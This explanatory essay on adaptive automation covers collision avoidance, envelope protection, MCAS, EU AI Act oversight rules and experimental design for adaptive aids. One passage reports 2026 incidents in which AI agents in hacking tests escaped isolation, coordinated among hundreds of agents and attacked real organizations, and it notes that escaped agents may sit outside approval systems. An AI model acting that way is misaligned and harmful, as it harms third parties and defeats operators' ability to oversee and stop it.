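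Whether the computer should act or ask depends just as much on the penalty for a needless action. When the computer took over identifying vehicles, an alarm that was right 39% of the time seemed to justify only an offer of help. Here a 10% chance that the hazard is real is enough for the computer to act, because the penalty for missing a hazard is twenty times the penalty for a needless action. If the penalty for a needless action were 50 instead of 5, the computer should ask unless the hazard was at least 38% likely to be real.

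### Braking for a driver, and holding the wheel

Inagaki and Sheridan ask whether a car should warn its driver or act by itself. In their first case, the vehicle ahead slows sharply and the driver hasn't braked. For a warning to prevent the crash, the computer has to recognize that the situation is unsafe and that the driver isn't braking, and the driver has to respond to the warning. If the probabilities of these three steps are 95%, 98% and 70% (invented figures), the warning works 65% of the time. Automatic braking doesn't depend on the driver's response, so it works 93% of the time.

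Automatic braking can never do worse than a warning on this measure, because the two formulas are identical except for the driver's response, which can only lower the result. The proof is correct but of limited use, because the choice depends on how much harm mistakes do. Needless warnings and needless braking are equally likely in the model, but a needless warning annoys the driver, while needless braking may cause a rear-end collision. Inagaki and Sheridan discuss these harms without putting numbers on them, so their formulas can't show when braking is better overall.

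Their second case is a driver who is about to change lanes in front of a faster car. The computer can warn the driver or resist the lane change. With "hard" protection, it ignores the driver's steering for a while. With "soft" protection, it makes the wheel stiffer, but a driver who is sure can push through. Hard protection prevents the most crashes, but if the computer is wrong about the faster car, the driver loses the chance to make a proper lane change. If the computer is wrong about the driver's intention, either kind of protection may do no harm, because a driver who isn't turning the wheel won't feel that it is stiff.

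In simulator experiments that Inagaki, Itoh and Nagai published in 2007 and 2008, drivers accepted automatic braking well but did not fully accept hard protection against a lane change, although it prevented crashes that warnings did not. The computer in these experiments never made a mistake, so distrust of a faulty machine can't explain the difference. Inagaki and Sheridan suggest that people will let a machine do what they have failed to do, but are reluctant to let it stop them from doing what they want. This fits the First Law, under which a computer may take a task from someone unasked. Drivers' reluctance is therefore a fairly good reason to let people override a machine that blocks them, but a poor reason to oppose automatic action in general.

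### Pulling up a fighter

Fighter pilots sometimes fly undamaged aircraft into the ground because they are disoriented, concentrating on a target or unconscious. According to DefenceTalk, the US Air Force had 34 such accidents with F-16s between 1992 and 2004, which caused 24 deaths. Weber (2024), in *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS*, attributes 75% of F-16 pilot deaths to this type of accident.

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, is meant to prevent these accidents. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that the Air Force began installing it across its F-16 fleet in 2013. The system compares the aircraft's projected path with a digital map of the terrain. It begins a recovery "at the last instant", according to the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Congressional report commends AFRL for life saving collision avoidance technology*. The pilot can override the recovery. Inagaki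 describes a 1999 version of such a system that first warned the pilot to pull up, did not intervene if he responded aggressively, and took control if he didn't.

Inagaki puts this at level 6 on Sheridan's scale and says that every level from 6 up violates the principle of human authority. That seems too strict. The computer acts without consent, but a conscious pilot who disagrees can still overrule it, so he keeps the last word.

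An automatic recovery system can reasonably act without the pilot's consent because it waits until the last instant. Suppose a fighter is descending at 150 metres per second and needs 400 metres of height to recover. An automatic recovery can wait until the aircraft is 400 metres above the ground. A warning has to allow, say, two seconds for the pilot to react, so it must come at 700 metres. In many dives, the pilot would have pulled out between those heights anyway. The later the computer decides, the more likely the hazard is real and the less likely the pilot could have answered a request for consent. Inagaki and Sheridan describe the same trade-off in cars, where a later judgment produces fewer false alarms but leaves a warned driver less time to react. Air Combat Command lists as a design requirement that the system should activate only when necessary to prevent a collision.

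Thuloweit's *Testers at Edwards meet with Auto GCAS survivor* reports on a trainee who passed out from the force of a turn in an F-16. Auto GCAS rolled the aircraft upright, and he survived. He would have died if the system had needed his consent to act, and a right to veto made no difference because he was unconscious.

The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. *Auto GCAS*, from Lockheed Martin, which helped develop the system, counts 12 aircraft and 13 pilots, perhaps because the two pages date from different times. Both organizations have an interest in the result, and each save rests on a judgment that the aircraft would otherwise have crashed, though that is hard to dispute when the pilot was unconscious. The laboratory's claim that the system can prevent 98% of such deaths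 concerns its capability, and a dozen saves can't confirm it. The counts also leave out needless recoveries, which should be weighed against the saves.

### Limits that a pilot can push through

Airliners with electronic flight controls can also keep pilots from flying outside safe limits, a feature called envelope protection. Airbus made the limits hard. Billings explains that the A320's computers don't let the pilot exceed set values for bank, pitch and angle of attack (the angle at which the wing meets the air; too large an angle causes a stall). To exceed them, the pilot has to turn off some of the flight-control computers.

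McDonnell Douglas gave its MD-11 soft limits, which pilots can override by applying more force. The control wheel on Boeing's 777 similarly resists a bank of more than about 35 degrees, but a pilot who pushes hard enough can go beyond it. Fighter designers had already disagreed about this. The American F-16 had hard limits, while the Soviet MiG-29 and Su-27 became harder to handle as the pilot approached the aircraft's limits. Mikoyan's chief test pilot said that this let pilots make full use of their intellect and initiative.

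Billings prefers soft limits because hard ones, he argues, give ultimate command to the designer, who isn't there. He cites several cases in which pilots exceeded the legal limits on acceleration and nearly always recovered the aircraft, though with damage. He also cites a pilot who banked a wide-body airliner at 50 degrees to avoid a collision. That example supports his argument less than it seems to, since an A320 pilot could have made the same turn within that aircraft's 67-degree limit.

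There is a good argument for hard limits too. A pilot who suddenly sees a mountain ahead in an A320 can pull the stick all the way back, and the computers will give the steepest climb they can without a stall. In an aircraft with soft limits, the pilot has to find that limit by feel, when pulling too hard could be fatal. But hard limits depend on the computers correctly detecting when the aircraft is near the limit. In 2008 a Qantas A330 over the Indian Ocean twice pitched nose-down, injuring 119 people. In its final report in 2011, the Australian Transport Safety Bureau traced this to the way the flight-control computers handled faulty angle-of-attack data.

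Nobody has settled which approach is safer. Billings says that emergencies in which a pilot needs to exceed the limits are so rare that it is hard to get evidence either way. One practical advantage of soft limits is that pilots override them with the control already in their hands. A pilot who pushes harder because the aircraft isn't responding is then doing the right thing, whereas at Nagoya pushing harder made matters worse.

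### MCAS

The Boeing 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward, which changed how the plane handled at high angles of attack. Boeing added a program called MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System) to compensate. MCAS used one sensor at a time. When that sensor showed a high angle of attack in manual flight with the flaps up, MCAS tilted the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail, by up to 2.5 degrees over about nine seconds to bring the nose down.

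On 29 October 2018 that sensor gave false readings on Lion Air Flight 610. MCAS pushed the nose down, the captain used the electric switches on his control column to bring it back up, and five seconds after he stopped, MCAS started again. This happened more than 20 times before the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. In March 2019 Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed after a similar failure, killing 157 people.

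Formally, the pilots were in charge throughout. They could interrupt MCAS with their electric switches and disconnect the stabilizer's motor with two cutout switches. On the evening before the Lion Air crash, another crew used the cutout switches on the same aircraft, with help from a third pilot in the cockpit, and landed safely.

In practice, the pilots found that authority hard to use. The false sensor reading set off several warnings at once, which made it harder to notice that the stabilizer was the real danger. Boeing had left MCAS out of the flight manual, so the Lion Air crew had no way of understanding what was pushing the nose down. On earlier 737s, pulling back on the column stopped the stabilizer from moving nose-down, but MCAS bypassed that feature, so this instinctive response didn't work. The Ethiopian crew did use the cutout switches, but by then the stabilizer was already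 tilted, and at high speed the load on it was apparently too great for them to turn it back with the hand wheel.

Repetition made matters worse, because a pilot could reverse most of each movement and still lose the aircraft. If a pilot undoes 2 degrees of each 2.5-degree movement, the aircraft ends every cycle half a degree further nose-down. After five cycles, it is 2.5 degrees further nose-down, the same as after one unopposed movement.

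The US House transportation committee's *The Design, Development and Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) reports that Boeing assumed pilots would react to a false activation within four seconds. One of the company's own test pilots had taken more than ten in a simulator, which would have been catastrophic in flight. In terms of the consent calculation, Boeing got two figures badly wrong. It assumed a needless action would do little harm because the pilot would quickly correct it. It also let MCAS act repeatedly on one sensor, although once that sensor has failed, every further reading of danger is likely to be false.

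Boeing's revised version of MCAS compares two sensors and acts only once for each event. It still moves the stabilizer without the pilots' consent, but never so far that they can't overcome it by pulling on the column.

### Software agents and the law

In 2026 two AI companies had full authority over their own software agents but failed to use it in time because they didn't know what the agents were doing. From 11 to 13 July, during a test of hacking skills, agents run by OpenAI attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) shows that OpenAI did not learn until 20 July that its agents were probably responsible. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, separately found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack.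 Anadolu Agency reported that Anthropic disclosed the same month that its models had broken into three real organizations during misconfigured tests going back to April. Either company could have shut its agents down at any moment, unlike the pilots of the 737 MAX, who knew that something was wrong but couldn't stop it. Requiring human approval for certain actions might not have helped, since agents that get outside their test environment may also be outside the system that asks for approval.

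The European Union's AI Act makes some practical power a legal requirement. Article 14 covers "high-risk" systems, such as those that employers use to select job applicants. Their makers must design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people in charge must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and spot when it is behaving abnormally;
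- stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it, or disregard or reverse what it has produced;
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data, two competent people must generally confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

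Article 14 does not require a computer always to ask before acting, so a system that acts at once may well comply if people can reliably overrule it. But a switch that stops the system is not enough. The original MCAS had one, but pilots who had never heard of MCAS could not understand its limits, and an aircraft whose stabilizer has stopped in a steep nose-down position is not in a safe state. The requirement that oversight be effective is harder to check, because the article sets no figure for how often, or how fast, a person has to succeed.

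The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026 to the uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2027 to AI built into products already covered by EU safety laws. An amending law postponed the dates to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for the products, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Article 14 doesn't apply directly to civil aircraft and cars, which have their own safety laws, but EU lawmakers must take it into account when they write new rules under those laws. The Act exempts systems used only for military purposes, such as one that automatically pulls a fighter up.

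## Testing a design against fixed and operator-switched automation

If pilots perform better with an adaptive aid than by hand, the improvement may come simply from having help, rather than from moving the task back and forth between pilot and computer. Leaving the computer on for the whole flight, or letting the pilot switch it on and off, might have worked just as well. Either would have been easier to build, and neither needs a detector that raises false alarms.

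### What to compare an adaptive aid with

Suppose a computer takes over identifying vehicles whenever it detects that the pilot is overloaded. A fair test would also have people fly the same mission under four other arrangements:

| Arrangement | What people get | What it means if they do better with the adaptive aid |
|---|---|---|
| Manual work | No help | Having the aid is better than not having it |
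| Static automation | The computer identifies vehicles throughout | Switching is better than leaving the aid on |
| Operator-switched automation | The same aid, with a switch | The computer chooses better moments than the pilot does |
| Matched help | The same amount of help, at times unrelated to need | The timing matters, and not just the amount of help or the change of routine |

An adaptive design should be tested against the best fixed design available. *Task load dependent decision referrals for joint binary classification in human-automation teams* (2025) describes a simulation that does this. A computer sorts items into two classes and refers some of them to a person, whose expected errors depend on how many items are referred. The researchers compared a policy that varies the number of referrals with two that keep it constant, and calculated the best constant number for each. Experimenters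 who test real people often leave the aid on throughout, which may be a poor fixed design and so easy to beat.

Experimenters often match the amount of help by "yoking", which means recording when one person got help and giving it to another person at the same times. Hilburn and colleagues used it to compare automation that people switched on themselves with automation that followed someone else's choices. But if both people fly the same scenario, the hard stretches come at the same moments for both, so the second person will often get help when they need it too. The comparison then measures only the benefit of following the individual. The experimenter has to move the help to other times to find out whether it should follow the workload at all. But badly timed help can do harm, so people might do better with the adaptive aid only because the mistimed help made the comparison group worse.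 Help on a regular schedule that people know beforehand avoids most of this problem.

In an invented example, people score 60 out of 100 by hand, 75 with matched help and 80 with the adaptive aid. Of the 20 points the adaptive aid adds, 15 come from having help and 5 from its timing. If people score 82 with static automation, the designer needs another reason to prefer the adaptive aid, such as better performance when the computer fails.

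Small differences take many more people to detect. For two separate groups, a common rule of thumb is that an experiment needs about

16 × (*s* / *d*)²

people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference *d*, where *s* is the standard deviation of people's scores. If *s* is 15, the 20-point difference between the adaptive aid and manual work takes 9 people per group, and the 5-point difference in timing takes 144. A researcher with a dozen people per group will therefore probably find that the aid is better than nothing, and then find no significant difference from matched help even if timing matters.

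Testing each person under every arrangement takes fewer people, but the experimenter has to vary the order of the arrangements. People improve with practice, and a manual period might improve monitoring in the automated period that follows it, as it did in the 1996 experiment by Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy.

### What to measure

Performance on the other tasks matters as much as performance on the aided task, since the aid is supposed to free attention for them. Experimenters usually measure workload with signals from the body or a questionnaire such as the NASA Task Load Index, on which people rate factors such as mental demand and time pressure. To measure situation awareness, they can ask questions during the mission or check whether people notice changes on a map. They should also record how long the aid was on and how often it switched, because otherwise they can't tell whether an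 aid was better timed or simply gave more help.

Performance after the aid fails is harder to measure well. *Adaptive Automation for Human-Robot Teaming in Future Command and Control Systems* (Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo, 2007) describes an experiment by Rovira and colleagues in which people chose which enemy unit to attack and which friendly unit to use. Some had an aid that listed relevant facts, such as distances, while others had one that recommended a choice, as a ranked list, a top three or a single best option. The recommendations were right either 80% or 60% of the time. Correct recommendations improved accuracy more than the facts did. When the aid was wrong, accuracy fell drastically with all three kinds of recommendation but not with the facts alone, and it fell most when the aid was right 80% of the time.

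If the aid fails often during a test, the experimenter gets plenty of data, but from people who have learned not to rely on it, so the test will underestimate the harm from a rare failure. Showing each person only one failure is more realistic but provides very little data per person. With one failure each, it takes about 80 people per group to reliably tell an aid whose failures 60% of people catch from one whose failures 80% catch.

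### Adaptive against fixed automation

Hilburn and colleagues' 1997 air traffic study had a strong set of comparisons. Workload rose least when controllers got advice only in heavy traffic. Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo report that the researchers judged workload by the controllers' pupils and heart rate variability, and that advice given only in light traffic worked less well, which shows that the benefit depended on when the advice came. Constant advice was also worse, which is more surprising because it included the same help in heavy traffic. Perhaps the controllers spent effort reading advice they didn't need, or came to depend on it. These measures concern workload, and controllers who find the work easier don't necessarily handle the traffic better.

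Parasuraman and others published a similar comparison in 2007, using a simulated reconnaissance mission like the one in De Visser's experiments. In one condition, people did everything by hand. In another, the computer took over identifying targets at a fixed point. In the third, adaptive condition, it took over only if people had noticed fewer than half of the changes on a map. Before the automation came on, people noticed changes equally well in all three conditions. Afterwards, they noticed more changes with either kind of automation than by hand, and the most with the adaptive kind. Their answers to questions about the threat from enemy units followed the same pattern. They also reported less workload with either kind of automation than by hand.

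It's not obvious why the adaptive rule did better than the fixed one. People who were doing badly got help under both rules. The main difference was that people who were doing well kept the identification task under the adaptive rule. They may have noticed more changes without the computer than with it, perhaps because a takeover would have distracted them. The help may also have come at a better moment, or any change of routine may make people more alert.

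Ruff, Calhoun and colleagues (2013), in *Adaptive Automation for Multiple Aerial Vehicle Supervisory Control*, tested the idea that the benefit comes from the change in automation level itself. The level changed with performance for one group and with elapsed time for the other. The two groups performed about equally well, but the level changed significantly more often in the performance-based group. Good timing may have helped that group while the extra switching hurt it, so the researchers recommended a yoked experiment.

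This result seems to conflict with Wilson and Russell's, whose participants did better when help was triggered by overload than when it came at random. The triggers may explain the difference. Wilson and Russell used signals from the body, while Ruff and colleagues used performance. Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo warn that performance measures can take from tens of seconds to many minutes to show a change, and help that arrives several minutes late is hardly better matched to the operator's current need than help given on a timer.

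A trigger can avoid this delay if the difficulty is predictable. Scallen and Hancock (2001), in *Implementing Adaptive Function Allocation*, had pilots do a tracking task while monitoring systems and identifying targets. Tracking reliably got worse when a target first appeared on the surface. Adaptive help, triggered by a combination of the pilot's performance and mission events, countered this drop. The pilots also estimated time better and monitored the systems better, although the computer never helped with monitoring. This agrees with Hancock's finding that pilots steered most accurately when the computer did all the targeting. Tracking became more variable when the pilot and the computer each did part of a task, which may be a drawback. Because the drop in tracking was so predictable, a rule that always helped when a target appeared might have worked equally well, so the experiment is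 better evidence for triggering help by mission events than by the pilot's performance.

A computer could also step in when people make poor decisions. A poor decision by an air traffic controller often creates more work later, so correcting it early might prevent an overload. *Adaptive automation based on air traffic controller decision making* reports that this kind of support made simulated traffic safer and more efficient than manual control. *Evaluation of a Decision-Based Invocation Strategy for Adaptive Support* (IJtsma, Borst and colleagues, 2022) describes a test of such a trigger with people doing a simplified version of the job. Despite the earlier success, IJtsma and colleagues suggest that it may be more fruitful to help controllers put information together and leave them full authority over decisions. This fits the results of Rovira and colleagues, in which people given only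 information did no worse when the aid was wrong.

### Letting the operator switch

A computer that changes its own share of the work can surprise operators, who may then lose track of which tasks are theirs. Letting operators control the switch avoids this surprise but gives them one more decision to make. Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo describe this as a trade-off between unpredictability and workload.

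In a simulation where people supervised several autonomous vehicles, Kidwell and colleagues (2012) compared letting participants set the level of automation with letting the computer set it according to their performance. When participants set it themselves, they had more workload, but they noticed more changes and were more confident in their decisions. *Human-Centered Human-AI Collaboration (HCHAC)* (2025) cites a 2022 review by Gloria Calhoun, one of Kidwell's co-authors, as suggesting that people tend to prefer setting the level themselves. An earlier experiment by Harris, Hancock and others, described in Morrison's volume, found that people did better when they could switch between manual and automatic control than when they had only one of them.

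In the experiments by Morris and Rouse, however, overall performance was better when the computer controlled the switching. How the computer timed its switches may explain the conflicting results. Morris and Rouse's computer used models of how people perform at the task. In the yoked experiment by Hilburn and colleagues, where switching did less harm if people controlled it, the computer copied the choices of a different person. In Kidwell's experiment, it reacted to performance, which may change too late. People may choose better moments than a bad trigger but worse ones than a good trigger. If so, the experimenter's choice of trigger can determine which arrangement performs better.

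People may also hardly use the switch. The eight students in the fatigue experiment by Harris and colleagues could automate the steering during two 20-minute periods. They used the automation for an average of 280 seconds (23%) in the first period and 168 seconds (14%) in the second, but the students differed so much that this drop wasn't statistically significant. Meanwhile, their average error in managing fuel rose from 522 to 1,178 gallons. When the display showed them how busy the next two minutes would be, they used the automation slightly less, though again not significantly.

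Kirlik showed why the students may have been right not to use the aid more. An aid such as an autopilot removes some work but adds other work, because the operator has to program it, turn it on and turn it off. Kirlik modelled how a well-adapted operator would use such an aid, depending on three features of the task situation and three of the aid, and found that under some combinations the best strategy is to leave it off.

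An invented case shows how this can happen. Steering by hand takes 40% of a pilot's attention, and watching the autopilot steer takes 10%. It takes 6 seconds of full attention to set the autopilot and 4 seconds to turn it off. If the autopilot steers for *T* seconds, the pilot saves

0.3*T* − 10

seconds of attention. The autopilot therefore isn't worth using for less than about 33 seconds. On a 20-second stretch, the pilot loses 4 seconds by using it, and on a two-minute stretch the pilot gains 26.

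Even then, the gain is useful only if the pilot needs the freed attention for something else. If the other tasks take half of the pilot's attention, the pilot can do them and steer by hand with 10% to spare. The autopilot would free attention the pilot doesn't need, and the ten seconds spent on the controls could come at a bad moment. An aid can therefore go unused in quiet periods because it offers no benefit, and in busy periods because the pilot can't spare the time to set it up.

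The designer can use the same formula to decide what to improve. In this case, a quicker control helps far more than a better autopilot. An autopilot that needs only 5% of the pilot's attention lowers the break-even point from 33 seconds to 29, while a control that takes 1 second to set instead of 6 lowers it to 17.

An awkward switch makes the test unfair because it handicaps only the people who have to use it. If the adaptive group never has to program the autopilot, the experiment compares two interfaces as well as two ways of deciding when to automate. Both groups should have the quickest control the designer can provide. The experimenter should also calculate when the aid would have been worth using and compare people's choices with that, instead of assuming that more use is better.

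### The Pilot's Associate and its successor

By far the most money went into building complete systems. In *From Associate Systems to Augmented Cognition*, Miller and Dorneich (2006) conservatively estimate that more than 15 major programmes in at least five countries had spent $240 million on "associate" systems, with two American programmes accounting for about two thirds of that sum. An associate is software that tracks the mission, the aircraft and the pilot, infers what the pilot is trying to do, and offers plans or carries out tasks.

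The Pilot's Associate was for single-seat fighters. In 1985 the US Air Force and DARPA awarded two teams, led by Lockheed and McDonnell Douglas, about $40 million each. Each team's system had two parts that assessed the situation, two that made plans, and an interface to the pilot. By 1991 both teams had demonstrated their systems in a full simulated mission.

The Army's Rotorcraft Pilot's Associate was designed for two-pilot attack and scout helicopters. It cost nearly $80 million and was the Army's largest research and development programme for much of its life. McDonnell Douglas won the contract in 1995, and the programme ended in 1999 after a year of test flights in a modified Apache. The system flew more than 90 tests.

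The designers let these systems take some actions on their own, but wanted the pilot to authorize each kind of action whenever feasible, whether before the mission, just before the action or at other times during the flight. In the helicopter, pilots could also correct the computer's estimate of what they were doing. For example, they could indicate that they weren't planning to attack and that the computer should stop helping them do so. Such corrections add an operator-switched control to an adaptive system, and the control applies to the pilot's goals instead of single tasks.

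"Whenever feasible" allows for emergencies. Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo recommend a more explicit rule for later military systems, which they do not attribute to the helicopter programme. At least at first, the computer should either ask permission or announce that it will act unless the operator overrides it. But it may carry out specific tactical or safety responses without permission when it has to protect the crew.

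Miller and Dorneich describe the pilots as conservative and mistrustful, and often unwilling to use an associate in realistic conditions unless they could control or at least override it. Pilots' early ideas about how they wanted to work with the system often changed after only a short time using it, which is a reason not to rely on interviews alone. In *AdaptiveCoPilot* (2025), a study of cockpit guidance that adapts to the pilot's mental state and uses a language model, participants and experts agreed that the pilot should always be in command. One participant worried that pilots who got used to the computer's decisions would react more slowly, but only a trial can show whether that happens.

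Miller and Dorneich also report that the interface typically took 5% or less of the effort to develop an associate, although the pilot experiences every fault in the system through it. Teams were tempted to build the parts separately and combine them at the end, which rarely worked. A designer who wants to know whether an associate helps therefore has to test the whole system early and repeatedly, because a confusing display will make a good planner look bad.

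Parts of these systems outlived the programmes. Boeing and the Army used the technology in further research. Some of the lessons, and occasionally the code, went into software for oil refineries and for monitoring elderly people at home. Miller and Dorneich wrote in 2006 that associate technology was going into the F-22 fighter, but their source was a web page from ISX, a contractor. They call Microsoft's Office Assistant, the animated paper clip "Clippy", the most widely deployed associate, though Microsoft developed it separately. Office workers could ignore it or turn it off, so its spread is very weak evidence of whether pilots would accept an associate.

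More than 90 test flights are good evidence that an associate can work in a real helicopter, but they don't by themselves show that it should be adaptive. Testing that would require crews to fly with the same displays and planner, once with the computer deciding when to help and once with the pilots deciding.

### A helicopter crew with drones

Researchers at the Bundeswehr University Munich have built a more recent associate for a two-person helicopter crew. One pilot flies while the commander also directs several uninhabited aircraft that scout the route. In *Workload-adaptive and task-specific support for cockpit crews*, Brand and Schulte (2021) have the computer let the crew do the job for as long as possible, a rule very close to Rouse's manual default.

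The computer has a list of all the tasks the crew may have to do, with the demand that each one makes on eight kinds of mental resource, such as reading text or thinking about positions in space. It infers what the pilots are doing from their eye movements, speech and use of the controls. It then compares this with the mission plan, looks for neglected tasks and predicts when too many tasks will coincide. If it finds a problem that the crew isn't already working on, it has three stages of help:

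1. If the crew could handle the problem along with everything else, it draws their attention to it with a message.
2. If that would be too much, it simplifies the situation, for example by adding a button that carries out a proposed solution, or by raising the level of automation.
3. If the crew can't handle the problem and the risk is high, it does the task itself.

In one simulated mission, the helicopter took off with a heavy load while enemy troops approached. The pilot was busy with the take-off and with finding his position on the map, and hadn't done the after-take-off checklist, which includes switching on the helicopter's electronic defences. The computer detected that the pilot was overloaded and completed the checklist. The pilot rated his agreement that he had felt supported as 6 on a scale from 1 to 7.

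Brand and Schulte went through 45 interventions with the crews, who were trained military helicopter pilots:

| The pilots' judgment | Share of interventions |
|---|---|
| The type of help suited the situation | 93% |
| The help was useful | 87% |
| They felt supported | 84% |
| The timing was appropriate | 78% |
| They clearly understood the type of help | 78% |
| They had enough time to solve the problem | 67% |
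| The computer took away too much work | 11% |
| The computer did too little | 14% |

These ratings are good for a system that interrupts pilots and sometimes does their work. But in about one case in five, the pilots didn't clearly understand what kind of help they were getting, which is a weakness in a system meant to keep the crew involved. Brand and Schulte suggest that the computer announce changes in advance.

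According to Brand and Schulte, the computer prevented the loss of the helicopter several times, for example by lowering the landing gear at the last moment. But all the crews had the aid, so nobody knows how often a crew without it would have acted in time. Some of these rescues also didn't need an adaptive system. A fixed rule that always lowered the gear before a landing would have saved the helicopter too, and a computer could do the after-take-off checklist on every flight. The adaptive design is more likely to be worth its complexity for problems like replanning a route around a new threat, where the crew's judgment matters and the best form of help depends on how busy they are.

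Brand and Schulte deliberately ran an exploratory trial without a comparison group. Few military helicopter pilots are available, each needs a lot of training on the system, and complex missions never unfold the same way twice. Despite these obstacles, a simulator could withhold the help after randomly chosen triggers for comparison, without needing more pilots.

### STAR-SKY and learned rules

Paul, Durrmeyer and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Autonomy in the Air Force*, did compare different arrangements. Their team includes researchers from the defence company Thales, the French air force academy and the US Air Force Research Laboratory. In their simulator, STAR-SKY, people fly a Rafale fighter, strike ground targets, refuel in the air and avoid missiles and forbidden zones. They flew without assistance, with a simple autopilot that they could turn on, or with an AI system that recommended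 taking over and did so if they accepted. The averages from the pilot study were:

| | No assistance | Autopilot with a switch | AI recommends taking over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance | 64% | 81% | 89% |
| Missed strikes | 33% | 12.5% | 8% |
| Time | 10.4 min | 10.5 min | 9.3 min |
| Workload (out of 20) | 14.4 | 13.4 | 12.6 |
| Alertness (out of 5) | 2.8 | 3.0 | 4.4 |

The AI condition had the best result on every measure, and Paul and colleagues conclude that dynamic allocation improves performance and reduces mental demand. There are several reasons to doubt this conclusion.

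The protocol lists the flights in the order no assistance, autopilot, AI, and then the same order again. If everyone flew in that order, each AI flight came one flight after an autopilot flight and two after an unassisted one. The mission stayed the same apart from details such as radio frequencies, so people could learn it. If practice added 7.5 points of performance per flight, that would explain the whole difference between the autopilot and the AI. To explain the difference between the AI and no assistance, practice would have to add about 12 points per flight, which is a lot but not impossible for people who had only 20 minutes of training.

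The two aids also had different abilities. The autopilot controlled height and heading, while the AI could also take the aircraft to its next goal. The experiment therefore can't separate the benefit of a recommendation from the benefit of a more capable machine. Someone who could turn on the same AI with a switch might have done equally well.

Finally, the study was probably very small. Paul and colleagues give no sample size or significance tests, but the average workload, alertness and performance figures are all consistent with whole numbers or simple fractions divided by eight and then rounded. That would fit four people flying each condition twice. With three targets per flight, each condition would then have had 24 strikes, and people would have missed eight without assistance, three with the autopilot and two with the AI. If this inference is right, people missed only one fewer strike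 with the AI than with the autopilot. Paul and colleagues present the study as a first trial of their simulator, and it is more useful as that than as evidence about who should do the switching.

Other researchers have replaced hand-written rules for allocating tasks with learned ones. *Formulating Reinforcement Learning for Human-Robot Collaboration through Off-Policy Evaluation* (2026) uses reinforcement learning (learning from rewards which actions work best) to decide when a computer should take over tasks in a NASA test battery. On what was apparently the tracking task, the learned policy and a rule-based one automated equally often, but performance was better with the learned policy. Since the amount of help was roughly the same, this suggests that the learned policy chose better moments to automate.

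On the other tasks, the learned policy did worse. The rule-based policy produced the fewest failures in fuel management, a slow task that needs steady attention. In communications, the learned policy automated most often and had the highest failure rate, about 26%. The researchers suggest that too much automation made people less responsive to spoken commands. The failures may instead have caused the automation, because a policy that steps in when people are failing will step in most often where they fail most. An experimenter could distinguish these explanations by imposing the same high rate of automation on people who were coping well.

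### Who takes part, and for how long

Students are cheap to recruit and numerous, but tests with them may not show how professionals would use an aid. An experienced pilot prepares for a busy period by doing some tasks early and putting off others. Someone who learned the job an hour ago can't do that, and will probably also be worse at deciding when to turn on an aid. Tests with novices may therefore make computer-switched automation look better than it would be for professionals. In the monitoring experiments that Morrison's volume describes, pilots lost some of their ability to catch failures, but less than people without pilot training did.

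Short sessions could bias the results in either direction. An adaptive aid is most surprising on the first day, so its unpredictability may matter less after a month. Trust may also grow by then, and people who trust the aid may stop checking it. Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo note that several simulation studies contradict the fear that computer-switched automation harms situation awareness, but they say it isn't clear whether this would hold in practice.

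Simulators add a problem of their own, because experimenters make them busy. Nobody wants to pay pilots to sit through eight quiet hours for the sake of ten hard minutes. Suppose an adaptive aid improves performance by 10 points when people are overloaded, but its false alarms reduce it by 1 point when they aren't. In a simulator where people are overloaded half the time, the average gain is

0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 1 = 4.5 points.

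In service, where they might be overloaded 5% of the time, it is

0.05 × 10 − 0.95 × 1 = −0.45 points.

The same aid improves average performance in the simulator and slightly worsens it in service. The gains and losses cancel out when people are overloaded about 9% of the time. The aid may still be worth having if a mistake during an overload is much more serious than one in a quiet period. To decide, a designer needs separate results for busy and quiet periods, and an estimate of how often each occurs on a real flight.
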